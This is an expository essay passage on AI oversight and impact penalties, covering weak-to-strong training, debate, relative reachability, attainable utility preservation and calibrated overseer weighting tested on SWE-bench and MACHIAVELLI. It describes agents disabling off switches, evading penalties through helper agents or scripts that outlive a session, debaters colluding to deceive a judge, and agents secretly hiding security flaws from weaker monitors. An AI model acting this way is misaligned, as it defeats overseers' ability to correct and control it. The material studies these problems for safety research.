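There is also evidence that a model can turn out better than the feedback it receives. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), strong models learn from labels produced by weaker ones. The hope is that the strong model already contains much of the knowledge needed for the task, so training only has to draw it out, and the model's answers will differ from the labels where the labels are wrong. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, the strong model outperforms the weaker one by at least as much as their predictions differ. According to the paper, too much training also makes the strong model fit the weaker model's mistakes. I expect weak-to-strong training to work best when the mistakes are scattered, because a model can learn a consistent bias as easily as the task.

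Imperfect feedback can also be better than none. The reward model for Claude 2 sometimes scored sycophantic answers higher than truthful ones, but using it to select answers from a deliberately sycophantic model still made the results more truthful. On the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of the selected answers were still sycophantic, compared with about 25% for an ideal judge that always chose the truthful answer when there was one. Recchia and colleagues cite several studies in which feedback from small, specialised checking models improved a much stronger model.

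Help from AI can also improve the overseer. Engels and colleagues cite two 2024 studies of debate, by Khan and by Kenton, in which stronger debaters could make judges more accurate. Khan's judges did worse when a stronger model argued alone, so the benefit may come from an opponent with an incentive to expose mistakes. However, Engels and colleagues point out that two advanced models might instead cooperate to deceive the judge.

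### From small models to large ones

Small training experiments are good for identifying causes. Wen and colleagues could change the reward and keep the rest of the training the same, which OpenAI can't do in retrospect with the GPT-4o update. But such experiments can't show how often the same problem occurs in large commercial models. Companies combine many reward signals, and one may limit the effect of another's errors, as OpenAI believes its main signal did before the update.

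Larger models may bluff less because they can answer more questions correctly, but they may also learn more precisely what their raters overlook. Shapira and colleagues cite studies in which sycophancy increased with model size. Yet several recent Claude models scored close to zero for sycophancy in Bhattacharjee's tests, so size evidently isn't the only factor. Nobody has published a comparable result for the kind of error that Wen studied, which would require people to judge a leading model's answers before and after RLHF on questions with known answers.

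Most of these experiments also rewarded a single answer. An agent that acts over many steps could learn to arrange a favourable rating long before it receives one. The training method MONA tries to prevent this.

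## Penalising impact: the definitions and the arguments

An agent that changes very little can do only limited harm, even if it has the wrong goal and its overseer never notices. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, give the example of a very powerful agent whose goal is to filter spam from an email account. It could do this by shutting down the internet. If it also had to avoid changing the world, it would only delete a few more messages.

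Designers can usually say what they want an agent to do, but they can't list everything it should leave alone. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, describe the latter as the "do nothing else" part of an instruction. An impact penalty, which lowers the agent's reward as its impact grows, might protect things that nobody thought to mention. The main proposals differ in how they measure impact.

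### Comparing futures with and without the agent

Armstrong and Levinstein write the agent's objective as

*U* = *u* − μ*R*,

where *u* is success at the task, *R* is impact, and μ (mu) is the weight on impact. They put a ceiling on *u* that the agent can nearly reach without much difficulty, and no ceiling on *R*. Otherwise the agent might accept an enormous impact in exchange for even greater success.

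They measure impact against a world in which the agent never turns on. This comparison only makes sense if that world is possible. The signal that starts the agent could, for instance, pass through an unstable gas that very occasionally blocks it. The agent then compares the likely future if the signal arrives (*X*) with the likely future if the gas blocks it (¬*X*).

The two futures will always differ in the positions of some atoms. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore describe each future by a long list of coarse variables, perhaps billions of them, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. Nobody has to measure these variables. The agent estimates how probable each combination of values *V* is in the two cases, and one version of the penalty is the largest difference:

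*R* = max |*P*(*V* | *X*) − *P*(*V* | ¬*X*)|.

They expect that an agent couldn't take over the world without disturbing many of these variables, and that each added variable makes a loophole harder to find.

This formula can miss large changes. Suppose there are a million equally likely combinations, and the agent's plan rules out half of them and doubles the probability of the rest. No probability changes by more than one in a million, so *R* is tiny. Adding up the differences in probability would reveal the change. Armstrong and Levinstein mention that "softer" versions of the formula could work.

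They also consider measuring impact by how easily someone could later detect that the agent had existed. A nineteenth-century Londoner who left no trace in any record had very little impact in this sense. An agent would have more impact if an observer needed fewer facts to establish, at odds of ten to one, whether it had existed. Another suggestion is to check whether the agent's existence affects any of a large set of goals that people might have.

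### Counting the states an agent can still reach

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) defines a measure of side effects that a program can calculate in a small simulated world. In one of the paper's two starting examples, an agent has to cross a room quickly and there is a vase on the shortest path. In the other, it has to make an omelette. Breaking the vase and breaking the eggs are both irreversible, so a ban on irreversible actions would also stop the agent from making the omelette. With a penalty instead of a ban, the agent would walk around the vase, because this takes only a little longer, but would still break the eggs, because it can't earn the large reward for an omelette otherwise.

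Their measure depends on how easily the agent can get from one state to another. If the fastest route from state *x* to state *y* takes *N* steps, then

reach(*x*, *y*) = γᴺ,

where γ is a discount factor. With γ at 0.99, a state ten steps away scores about 0.90. A state that the agent can never reach scores 0.

The simplest penalty would be 1 − reach(current state, baseline state), but this is already at its maximum after one irreversible action. Having broken one vase, the agent would have no reason to spare another ninety-nine. Krakovna and colleagues instead take an average over every state *s* in the simulated world:

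average of max(reach(baseline, *s*) − reach(current, *s*), 0).

They call this relative reachability. It measures how much harder the agent has made it to reach other states.

Suppose a room contains ten vases that nobody can repair. If we ignore everything except which vases are broken, there are 1,024 possible states. Breaking one vase puts half of them out of reach, so the penalty is 0.5 when γ is 1. Breaking a second raises it to 0.75, but the tenth adds less than 0.001. The penalty is therefore much larger for ten broken vases than for one, but almost the same for nine as for ten, because the measure gives every state the same weight. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the states that people care about, and learning those weights from human feedback.

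### Preserving what the agent could achieve

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) considers an agent's ability to pursue different goals, rather than its ability to reach different states. It treats reward design as a repeated process in which the designers specify a reward, watch what the agent does, and correct the reward. If a factory robot breaks expensive equipment in the first round, the designers can correct its reward at once, but the equipment stays broken. The robot should therefore remain able to pursue whatever goal they eventually settle on.

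Nobody knows in advance what that goal will be. But breaking a vase interferes with every goal that involves the vase, so an agent that stays able to achieve many different goals will probably stay able to achieve the right one. This matters for a fallible overseer, who may discover a false approval only months later, because a correction helps much more if the agent hasn't yet done anything irreversible.

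Turner and colleagues call their method attainable utility preservation. The designer supplies some auxiliary goals, each with its own reward. For each auxiliary goal *i*, let *Qᵢ*(*s*, *a*) be the discounted total that the agent could earn if it took action *a* in state *s* and then pursued only that goal. This is its attainable utility for the goal. Writing ∅ for doing nothing, they define

penalty(*s*, *a*) = Σ |*Qᵢ*(*s*, *a*) − *Qᵢ*(*s*, ∅)|

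scale(*s*) = Σ *Qᵢ*(*s*, ∅)

new reward = *R*(*s*, *a*) − λ × penalty(*s*, *a*) / scale(*s*),

where *R*(*s*, *a*) is now the reward for the task and λ (lambda) is the penalty weight. They interpret λ loosely as the designer's belief about how far the task reward might be wrong.

The penalty is divided by a scaling term because the units of the auxiliary goals are arbitrary. Without it, doubling all the auxiliary rewards would double the penalty without changing the agent's real impact. An action that makes every auxiliary goal worthless has a scaled penalty of 1. Ending the task has this effect in the simulated worlds, because the agent can't receive any reward afterwards. If finishing brings a reward of 1, the agent receives 1 − λ after the penalty, so it never finishes when λ is above 1.

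The division is also risky. Arbital's *Low impact*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, describes Eliezer Yudkowsky's alarm at a proposed penalty whose denominator could come very close to zero. An agent with such a penalty would spend all its effort on reducing tiny chances of a vast penalty. Turner and colleagues require the scale to be positive, but it could still be very small. They also let the designer divide by the penalty for some mild action instead.

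The vertical bars in the formula mean that gains count as well as losses. Counting gains discourages the agent from disabling its off switch, although a more capable agent could serve the correct goal better. Suppose doing nothing would lead to shutdown, which leaves two auxiliary values near 0, while disabling the switch would keep them at 10 and 8. A penalty for losses alone would be zero, because disabling the switch lowers neither value. Counting gains makes the change about 18.

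In Carey's example, an agent avoided its off switch because a programmer had made a mistake in its description of the human's goal. An impact penalty doesn't rely on that description, so it could still deter such an agent if its weight were high enough. But the penalty also applies to useful gains, and Krakovna and colleagues warn that this can get in the way of desirable changes. For example, a cleaning robot might leave a broken lift alone because repairing it would let the robot reach more floors.

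Relative reachability is close to a special case of the same calculation, with one auxiliary goal for each state and a penalty only for losses.

### A worked example

An agent has to cross a room and can treat each route as a single action. One auxiliary goal depends on something elsewhere in the room, and the other on the vase. If the agent does nothing, the two goals have values of 10 and 8, which add up to a scale of 18.

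| Choice | Task reward | Auxiliary values | Total change | Scaled penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 10 and 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Short route, which breaks the vase | 1.0 | 10 and 0 | 8 | 0.444 |
| Detour, which spares it | 0.9 | 9.5 and 8 | 0.5 | 0.028 |

The short route is worth 1.0 − 0.444λ and the detour 0.9 − 0.028λ. The agent takes the short route and breaks the vase if λ is below 0.24, and takes the detour if λ is between 0.24 and about 32. Above that, even the detour's penalty outweighs its reward, so the agent does nothing.

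A designer could start with a weight of 100 and halve it until the agent did something useful, which would happen at 25, well inside the safe range. If the detour were more disruptive and reduced the first auxiliary value to 3, its penalty would rise to 0.389, and the agent would take the detour only if λ were between 1.8 and about 2.3. Halving from 100 would skip this range, going from 3.125, where the agent does nothing, to 1.5625, where it breaks the vase.

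Armstrong and Levinstein warn that a designer might turn the weight down a million times without seeing any action, and that the next step could lead straight to dangerous behaviour. There may also be no safe weight. In the example, the safe range disappears once the detour has a penalty of 0.4 or more, because the detour then has at least as much impact per unit of reward as breaking the vase.

### What to compare the agent's actions with

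The worked example compares each action with doing nothing, but other baselines are possible. An obvious one is the state of the world when the agent started. This baseline gives the agent a reason to prevent changes that would happen without it. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, a conveyor belt in a sushi restaurant carries a dish towards a hungry customer. Once the customer has eaten it, nobody can restore the starting state, so the agent can reduce its penalty by taking the dish off the belt. An agent working among people would have a similar reason to block many of the changes they wanted to make.

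The baseline could instead be the state the world would have reached if the agent had done nothing from the beginning. The customer would have eaten the sushi in that case too, so the agent has no reason to interfere. But this baseline can lead the agent to undo its own good work. Krakovna and colleagues consider an agent that earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. In the baseline the vase is broken, so the agent is penalised at every step while the vase is intact. If the rescue earns 1 point and the penalty is 0.1 points for each of the next 20 steps, leaving the vase safe brings a total penalty of 2 points. The agent does better by collecting its reward and putting the vase back on the belt.

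Turner and colleagues avoid this with the stepwise inaction baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that step only. Once the vase is off the belt, it stays safe whether or not the agent does anything else, so the agent receives no further penalty.

However, looking only one step ahead misses delayed effects. Suppose an agent has two steps to disable its off switch, and its only auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for each step it stays on. With a discount factor of 0.996, the attainable value is 250 if it disables the switch now. If it does nothing now, the value is 249, because it could disable the switch on the next step. The penalty is therefore only 1, although the action determines whether the agent stays on. Turner and colleagues address this by simulating what would happen if the agent did nothing for several steps after each of the two choices. The agent stays on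 in only one of the simulations, so the difference in attainable value is large.

Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, object that assuming inaction after every action is unrealistic. When an agent plans a jump, for example, the simulation leaves out the actions it would take to land. They also point out that it is sometimes desirable for an agent to undo the effects of its actions. An agent on its way to the shops opens the front door, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door. The stepwise baseline penalises the agent for the broken vase when it opens the door, and closing the door does not cancel that penalty.

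A good baseline would let the agent undo the side effects of its methods but not the purpose of the task. Lindner and colleagues suggest using a causal model to distinguish the two in tasks with a definite end point, but they regard the general problem as unsolved.

Doing nothing isn't always safe. A driverless car on a winding road will crash if it stops steering. Krakovna and colleagues note that if impact is measured against doing nothing, the car would not be penalised for spilling coffee inside, since the crash would have spilled it anyway. A baseline of "follow the road" would be better, but somebody has to choose it for that task.

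### Endless small effects

Arbital's entry points out that every action affects everything, if only slightly. A twitch of the thumb has a minute gravitational effect on atoms across the galaxy. If impact meant the number of things an agent affects, every action would get the same maximum penalty, so the penalty wouldn't influence the agent's choices. A simple agent might behave cautiously in every test because it doesn't know about most of its effects, but it could lose that caution once it understood physics better.

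The weather makes this worse, because small disturbances grow into large ones. If anything the agent does will alter the weather, a crude measure of physical change might rate deliberately causing a hurricane as no worse than walking to the shops.

Armstrong and Levinstein reply that only predictable changes should count. In their example, an AI serves apricots instead of biscuits to an unpredictable voter, who then decides a very close election. The AI couldn't have foreseen this, so its choice of breakfast made neither result more likely in advance and counts as low impact. Deliberately causing a hurricane would count as an impact, because the AI would know it was making one more likely.

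Arbital's entry raises the worry that an agent could then release poison as long as it didn't know who would be hurt. I think coarse variables largely address this, because the agent could predict that more people would die without knowing which people, and the number of deaths could be one of the variables. A poison whose effects the agent fails to predict at all is a harder case, because no penalty based on the agent's own predictions can cover it.

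Lindner and colleagues argue that an agent able to foresee the detailed consequences of its actions would predict a large impact from nearly everything it could do, so it might do nothing. Making the agent worse at prediction would be a poor remedy, because it needs to foresee harm to avoid it. Lindner and colleagues favour comparing probabilities, as Armstrong and Levinstein do, but knew of no working method for doing so.

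Attainable utility avoids part of the difficulty because physical changes count only if they alter what the agent could achieve. Moving distant atoms, for example, doesn't affect its ability to clean a floor. But the agent still has to predict delayed effects, and Schimpf and Fluri, in *Open Problems in Negative Side Effect Minimization*, doubt that it can do this well in the real world, because it observes only part of its environment and errors accumulate as it simulates further ahead.

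### Which changes matter

Lindner and colleagues imagine an agent that runs a chemical plant and pays a penalty for the mass of waste it releases. Suppose it can choose between two equally productive reactions, one that releases a tonne of toxic waste and one that releases three tonnes of oxygen. The agent will choose the toxic reaction, because its waste weighs less. Scaling up the penalty may make the agent shut the plant down, but it will never make the agent prefer the reaction that releases oxygen. To fix this, the designer has to tell the agent that some kinds of waste are worse than others, which is a value judgement.

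Krakovna agreed in a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP that an impact measure probably can't be both useful and independent of what people value. She credited the point to the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah.

The same difficulty applies to the consequences of success. In one case from Arbital's entry, an agent cures cancer with as little impact as possible. The cure lowers the death rate, so the agent kills enough other people to bring it back to normal. A designer could exempt everything that follows from completing the task, but this would allow too much. If the task is to paint all cars pink, the exemption would rightly cover people noticing that their cars are pink. But if the agent used paint made of self-replicating machines, the exemption would also cover the harm if the machines went on to consume bystanders.

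Some unplanned changes are good. Lindner and colleagues add that an impact penalty would discourage the agent at the chemical plant from removing carbon dioxide from the air, even if it found a way to do so at no cost.

Supporters can reply that an impact measure can be useful even if it involves value judgements, as long as it needs fewer of them than a complete description of what people want. Telling an agent that toxic waste counts and oxygen doesn't is much easier than telling it how to run a factory well in every respect. Turner and colleagues also found that a few randomly generated auxiliary goals could be enough in very small simulated worlds.

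A contributor to the online discussion *best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures* doubts that this makes the overall problem easier. Splitting a problem in two helps only if each part can be solved separately, and defining impact may require most of the knowledge about human values that designers were trying to do without. I think this depends on the setting. A factory has few enough things worth protecting that its managers can probably name most of them. For an agent that can act anywhere on the internet, the list would be much closer to a full account of what people care about.

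### Acting through a helper

Attainable utility preservation limits changes in what the agent itself could achieve. *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* describes how an agent might get around this by building a second agent to help it. The first agent programs the helper to stay still for a moment and then pursue the task without restriction. Building the helper need not change how well the first agent could achieve its auxiliary goals, so it may incur no penalty. The first agent then does nothing, so with the stepwise baseline its penalty is zero by definition, whatever the helper does. A coding agent might do something similar by writing a script that runs after its session has ended.

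Simulating several steps of inaction closes part of this loophole. If the agent does nothing after building the helper, its actual behaviour matches the simulation, so the helper can't behave well in the simulation and badly in reality. Comparing with a world in which the agent never acted also imposes some limits. But the helper can still weaken the penalty, because the agent must avoid gaining the ability to change certain things, whereas the helper may gain it as long as it doesn't use it.

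The obvious fix is to count the helper's abilities as the agent's own, but the designer would then have to define what a helper is, which is hard. An agent could also achieve its goal by setting a boulder rolling, and it makes little sense to ask what the boulder could have achieved if it had pursued another goal.

The agent can also lower the penalty without a helper, by restricting itself, because the penalty depends on what the agent could do in future. Suppose it has to walk past a button that would greatly increase one of its auxiliary values. If it first makes itself unable to turn aside, it can walk past without gaining any ability to press the button.

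These examples prove that the loophole exists, but they don't show whether a trained agent would find it. A designer could also forbid an agent to start other programs, and an overseer could watch for attempts. These measures may be adequate for now, but they are less reassuring for very capable agents, because the penalty was meant to limit the damage when the overseer misses something.

### Large tasks and large numbers of agents

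Some tasks require a large impact. Schimpf and Fluri argue that people may one day want an AI system to protect them from a dangerous one, and an agent that avoided all large effects couldn't do this. The methods they reviewed don't distinguish between good and bad effects of the same size.

Armstrong and Levinstein answer that designers often know which large effect they want, even if they can't list the ones they fear. The designers could then exempt that effect from the penalty. For example, they could exempt the agent's message to its users, so that the agent could give useful advice but would have no reason to influence the world in any other way. The advice itself could still be dangerous, so someone has to judge it before acting on it.

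Their most ingenious suggestion uses two agents, Alice and Bob, to aim a laser at an asteroid heading for Earth. Alice calculates the horizontal coordinate and Bob the vertical one. Each acts as if the other were switched off. In that case the laser would miss because it lacked the other coordinate, so giving the correct number would have little impact. With both numbers, the laser deflects the asteroid. Neither agent has a reason to include something harmful in its answer, because that would count as an impact even if the other agent were off. The plan fails if the agents can see each other working.

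Alice and Bob succeed because two agents that each count as low-impact can have a large impact together. This could also happen when nobody wants it. Suppose two agents are each ready to drain a lake if the other doesn't. Each compares its own action with doing nothing, finds that the lake would be empty either way, and concludes that it has no impact. Arbital's entry describes a similar failure in which each of two agents serves as the other's backup.

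Making each agent ignore the others, as Alice and Bob do, would solve the problem with the lake, because each agent would count the whole loss as its own. Armstrong and Levinstein propose this but call it a patch, and they caution that patching tends to end "when we can no longer think of reasons it is unsafe". The patch also doesn't help if a thousand agents each take a thousandth of the water, because each agent's impact is small by any measure. Somebody who can see all thousand has to limit the total.

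### The choices left to people

An impact penalty doesn't need an overseer to approve each action, but people still have to choose the baseline, the auxiliary goals and the weight, and they can get any of these wrong. As the driverless car example shows, a bad baseline can leave almost any damage unpenalised.

A missing auxiliary goal can be just as harmful. If the designer in the vase example had included only the first goal, the short route would have had no penalty and the detour a penalty of 0.05. The agent would then break the vase whatever the weight on the penalty, and raising that weight would only strengthen its preference for the short route. Choosing goals at random offers some protection against such oversights, but it can't prioritise the things people care about most. The method also measures what the agent can achieve, which may differ from what people can achieve. Leaking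 someone's medical records could ruin that person's career and leave every auxiliary value unchanged, unless one of the goals depended on keeping the records private.

Choosing the weight on the impact penalty involves the same trade-off as setting an overseer's threshold. If the weight is too high, the agent refuses harmless and useful actions, much like an overseer issuing false vetoes, and if it is too low, harmful actions go ahead. A designer who lowers the weight step by step relies on someone to notice when the agent's behaviour becomes dangerous, which people often fail to do.

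*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) adjusts the weight automatically while the agent works and guarantees a limit on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. But someone or something still has to recognise those outcomes. If the limit were 1% and the overseer noticed only half of them, the true rate could presumably be about 2%.

The agent also has to estimate its own impact correctly. Schimpf and Fluri point out that the penalty offers little protection until the agent has learned what it could achieve for each auxiliary goal. If it learns in a simulation, its estimates may be wrong in the real world. Armstrong and Levinstein worry that an agent that can modify itself might change the part that makes these estimates, and so change what counts as impact.

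Even so, moving human judgement to the design stage has an advantage. Experts can take weeks over a baseline and test it in advance, whereas a programmer may have to judge hundreds of permission prompts in a day. But a mistake in the design affects every action the agent takes, and every copy of the agent. Because all the copies share the same bias, running more of them won't average it out.

Designers could also use an impact measure to direct an overseer's attention. Arbital's entry suggests listing a plan's largest effects so that the operators can decide which to allow. Lindner and colleagues propose that a high penalty could prompt the agent to ask for feedback. An overseer would then have far fewer requests to read, which should reduce approval fatigue. However, they would never see a harmful effect that the measure rated as small. This use may suit today's agents best. According to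 *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), work on the side effects of language-model agents has mostly dealt with evaluating the agents rather than training them.

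## Tests of impact penalties in simulated worlds and with language models

Researchers first tested impact penalties in grid worlds, simulated rooms of a few dozen squares in which an agent moves one square at a time. *AI Safety Gridworlds*, a set of test problems that Leike and colleagues published in 2017, includes a room where a box stands between the agent and its goal. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner, where it is permanently stuck. A slightly longer route leaves the box where the agent can push it back. The reward doesn't depend on where the box ends up, so an agent that only maximises reward takes the shortest route.

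Other small worlds expose faults in the penalties themselves. They include the two conveyor belts that Krakovna and colleagues described and the off switch in *Conservative Agency*. In worlds this small, a program can calculate exactly what an agent will do under a given penalty. If the penalty has a suitable weight, the outcomes follow from the definitions:

| World | Fault it exposes | What fails | What avoids the fault |
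|---|---|---|---|
| Box near a corner | Irreversible damage | Reward alone, or a penalty for every object moved | Relative reachability; attainable utility |
| Sushi on a belt | Blocking changes that people want | Comparison with the starting state | Comparison with doing nothing |
| Vase on a belt | Undoing good work after collecting the reward | Comparison with never having acted | Comparison with doing nothing at each step |
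| Off switch | Disabling the switch | Penalties for losses alone, including relative reachability | Attainable utility that counts gains and looks several steps ahead |

Passing a test in such a world is weak evidence that an impact penalty works, because the same researchers often designed both the penalty and the world. It mainly confirms that the program does what the penalty's definition requires. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, by Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, lists further limits of the early tests. Each level had one possible side effect, which happened immediately, and the same action always had the same result.

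### The Game of Life

In 2020 Turner and colleagues moved their tests to SafeLife, a set of levels based on Conway's Game of Life. In that game, each cell of a grid is alive or dead, and the number of living neighbours determines whether it changes at the next step. Simple patterns can develop chaotically. SafeLife adds an agent that walks around, creates and destroys cells, and can disturb a moving pattern just by coming near it. The levels have billions of possible states, and the agent sees only a window of 25 by 25 cells.

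The agent earned reward for building grey patterns in marked areas or for removing red cells. The levels also contained green patterns, which didn't affect the reward. The side-effect score measured how much the final arrangement of green cells differed from what it would have been without the agent. Disturbing one pattern typically added about 4 to the score.

The penalty used attainable utility with a single auxiliary goal that nobody had chosen for its content. The agent first moved at random for 100,000 steps while a neural network learned to compress the agent's observations into one number, which became the auxiliary reward. The agent spent the next million steps learning how much of this reward it could obtain, then trained on the task with a penalty for changing that amount.

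Turner and colleagues compared it with an agent that trained in the same way without a penalty:

| Task | Side effects, as a share of the unpenalised agent's | Task reward, compared with the unpenalised agent's |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns | 28% | Higher |
| Build patterns among more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |

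It's surprising that a penalty could increase the reward. Turner and colleagues suggest that the penalty may have guided the agent's learning, since the penalised agent also learned faster once its task training began.

Another agent received a simpler penalty for every cell that differed from the start of the level. On the first three tasks, this agent did at least as well as the attainable-utility agent on side effects but earned less reward. Very little changes by itself in those levels, so the starting state is nearly the same as the state the level would have reached without the agent, and the simple penalty closely matches the side-effect score. In the last task, where new cells keep appearing, this agent wandered and usually earned no reward.

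In a second set of experiments, which varied the settings on the first task, the results were sensitive to the penalty weight. At a weight of 0.1, the agent earned 30.9 points with a side-effect score of 2.19. At 0.5, the side-effect score fell to 0.99, but the agent earned only 12.1 points. At 5, the agent stopped moving.

The agent performed worse with more auxiliary goals. With four instead of one, it earned only 9.6 points and caused more side effects, and with eight it earned almost nothing. In the small grid worlds, extra goals had reduced side effects without hurting performance, and Turner and colleagues had no firm explanation for the difference. They suspect that one goal can be enough because destroying a pattern makes many goals at once harder to achieve.

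These experiments also cast doubt on the main result, that the penalised agent caused 28% of the unpenalised agent's side effects. With nearly the same settings, it now caused about 52%. When every episode took place in a new level, the figure was about 78%. The main comparison had tested agents on the levels they trained in, which is easier.

### A penalty weight that adjusts itself

A fixed weight on the impact penalty has to be right before the agent starts work. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, William Overman and Mohsen Bayati propose adjusting the weight after the agent starts. Their method, Calibrated Collective Oversight, also bases the penalty on scores from several overseers, which can be weaker language models, instead of on attainable utility.

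At each step the agent proposes several actions and gives each one a utility, *U*(*a*). One of the actions is a safe default, such as leaving the decision to a person. Each overseer *i* then gives every action a score, *qᵢ*(*a*). The penalty is the total difference from the default's scores:

Δ(*a*) = Σ |*qᵢ*(*a*) − *qᵢ*(default)|.

The agent takes the action with the highest *U*(*a*) − λΔ(*a*). Somebody or something then reports the harm ℓ on a scale from 0 to 1, and the weight changes:

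new λ = λ + η(ℓ − α),

where α is the rate of harm the designer will accept and η (eta) sets how fast the weight moves.

Suppose the target is 5% and η is 0.3. A harmful step raises λ by 0.3 × 0.95 = 0.285, and a safe step lowers it by 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.015. At each step, a coding agent chooses between a patch (a proposed code change) with utility 0.9 and a default with utility 0.3. The default has no penalty, so the agent uses the patch only if the patch scores above 0.3 after its penalty.

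| Step | λ before | Patch's penalty Δ | Patch's score | Agent's choice | Harm | λ after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.400 | 1.0 | 0.500 | Patch | 1 | 0.685 |
| 2 | 0.685 | 1.0 | 0.215 | Default | 0 | 0.670 |
| 3 | 0.670 | 0.2 | 0.766 | Patch | 0 | 0.655 |

After the first patch does harm, the agent rejects a second one that worries the overseers just as much, but accepts a third that they see as close to the default. Four more safe steps would lower λ to 0.595, and the agent would then accept another patch like the first. The rule never identifies which patches are harmful. It keeps lowering λ after safe steps until harm happens again, at a pace that allows about one harmful step in twenty.

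The guarantee depends on there being some weight *L* at which the agent always chooses the default. Above *L* there is no harm, so λ can only fall, and it can never rise more than one update past *L*. But λ rises with every harmful step, so a ceiling on λ is also a ceiling on the total harm. After *n* steps, the average harm is at most

α + ((*L* − λ₀)/η + 1)/*n*,

where λ₀ is the starting weight. This holds for any sequence of situations, even one that an adversary has chosen. The extra term can take a long time to shrink, however. If *L* is 1, λ₀ is 0 and η is 0.1, it equals 11/*n*. With a target of 5%, the guarantee after 100 steps is therefore only that harm stays below 16%, and it takes 1,100 steps to come within one point of the target.

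The proof requires that the set of situations and actions is finite, that at least one overseer scores each alternative differently from the default, and that the default is harmless in every situation. A driverless car whose default was to stop steering would fail the last condition, and raising the weight would make it more dangerous.

Someone must also observe the harm afterwards. Overman and Bayati show that the method tolerates random reporting errors, because they average out over time, but a consistent error can leave a permanent gap between the true rate and the target. The method also tolerates late reports if the delay has a limit. However, it treats an unnoticed security flaw as a safe step, so it lowers the weight when it should raise it.

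None of these conditions requires the overseers to judge well. An overseer who assigned each action a fixed random score would almost certainly satisfy them. Hitting the target rate is therefore evidence that the weight adjusts properly, but the quality of the overseers' judgement has to be assessed from how much useful work the agent still does.

### Results in programming and text games

Overman and Bayati tested the method on 300 real programming issues from SWE-bench Lite, each with tests that check whether a patch solves it. For each issue, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a thorough patch, a moderate one and a minimal one. The system gave thorough patches the highest utility and used the minimal patch as its default. In about half of the issues, the agent had secret instructions to hide a security flaw in the thorough patch. Ten copies of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, each saw the patch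 and four random files from the project, and rated how suspicious the patch looked.

For comparison, the last column below shows how many issues a system would solve if it ignored the overseers and used the thorough patch on a random share of issues and the default on the rest. The share is just large enough to produce the same rate of flawed patches.

| Target | Flawed patches used | Issues solved | Issues solved by random choice |
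|---|---|---|---|
| Always the default | 0% | 12.0% | – |
| 1% | 1.3% | 13.0% | 12.4% |
| 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% | 13.5% |
| 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% | 15.0% |
| 15% | 14.0% | 16.7% | 16.3% |
| 20% | 17.0% | 17.7% | 17.3% |
| 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% | 18.5% |
| No penalty | 55.0% | 29.0% | – |

The rate of flawed patches stayed near or below the target throughout. But the overseers added very little. At a target of 5%, they helped the system solve about two more issues out of 300 than random choice would have. Compared with always using the default, the system solved 7 more issues but let through 15 hidden flaws, which few software companies would consider worthwhile.

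Overman and Bayati conclude that weaker overseers constrained a stronger agent. The rate of flawed patches supports this, but the results don't show that the overseers could tell flawed patches from sound ones. This may be partly because the penalty formula counts differences in either direction, so a patch that every overseer considered much cleaner than the hasty default would also receive a large penalty.

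A weakness of random choice is that someone must know in advance how often the agent cheats. Overman and Bayati tested what happens when this rate changes by raising the share of issues with secret instructions from 20% to 80% partway through. With a target of 5%, their method let through 6.1% during the 80% period, while a majority vote of the overseers with an adjustable threshold let through 18.2%. The ability to adapt is the method's best-supported advantage.

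They also used MACHIAVELLI, a set of text-based adventure games in which players can often gain by lying, stealing or hurting others. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played two of the games, and five Haiku overseers each considered one ethical question, such as honesty or fairness. The default was the option with the fewest violations, and harm meant violations beyond that minimum. Each row averages ten runs of 100 steps.

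| Target | *Hero of Kendrickstone*: violations | Reward | *Pendragon Rising*: violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the default | 0% | 35.0 | 0% | 250 |
| 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 | 6.1% | 316 |
| 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 | 8.2% | 332 |
| 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 | 12.0% | 343 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 | 30.0% | 435 |

The overseers seem to have contributed more here. Mixing the two extremes at random would have earned less reward in five of the six cases, although this comparison is rough because early choices in a game affect later ones. In *Pendragon Rising*, even the loosest target for good behaviour reduced the reward by a fifth.

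However, Sonnet 4.5 also counted the violations. If it failed to recognise some kind of manipulation as a player, it could easily fail to recognise it as a judge, and neither the penalty weight nor the published rate would reflect the mistake. Under Overman and Bayati's definition, the harm in one step can also exceed 1 when an action breaks several rules, and the proof doesn't allow for this.

Finally, they compared the adjustable weight with a fixed one in a grid world where the agent tramples living things as it walks. Life is dense in summer and sparse in winter. When both versions did harm on about the same share of steps, the adjustable one earned 70 points and the fixed one 62. In sample walks, the adjustable one trampled less in summer (61 against 88) but more in winter (55 against 19), so its total was slightly higher. The rule measured only whether a step did harm, not how much.

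That is a serious limit when harms differ greatly in size, and Overman and Bayati acknowledge that their method is poorly suited to extremely rare catastrophes. The method raises the weight only after a harm has happened, and after a catastrophe nobody may be able to benefit from the increase.

### Lists of forbidden steps

Some developers penalise particular actions instead of using a general measure of impact. In *RLVP*, Li and Shi (2026) trained agents with a program that checks every action against rules written by hand. In one test, the agents worked at a command line, and the rules covered destructive commands, such as deleting a database. An agent lost reward for each action that broke a rule, but it still earned reward for completing the task and for steps that complied with a rule, such as checking a condition before acting.

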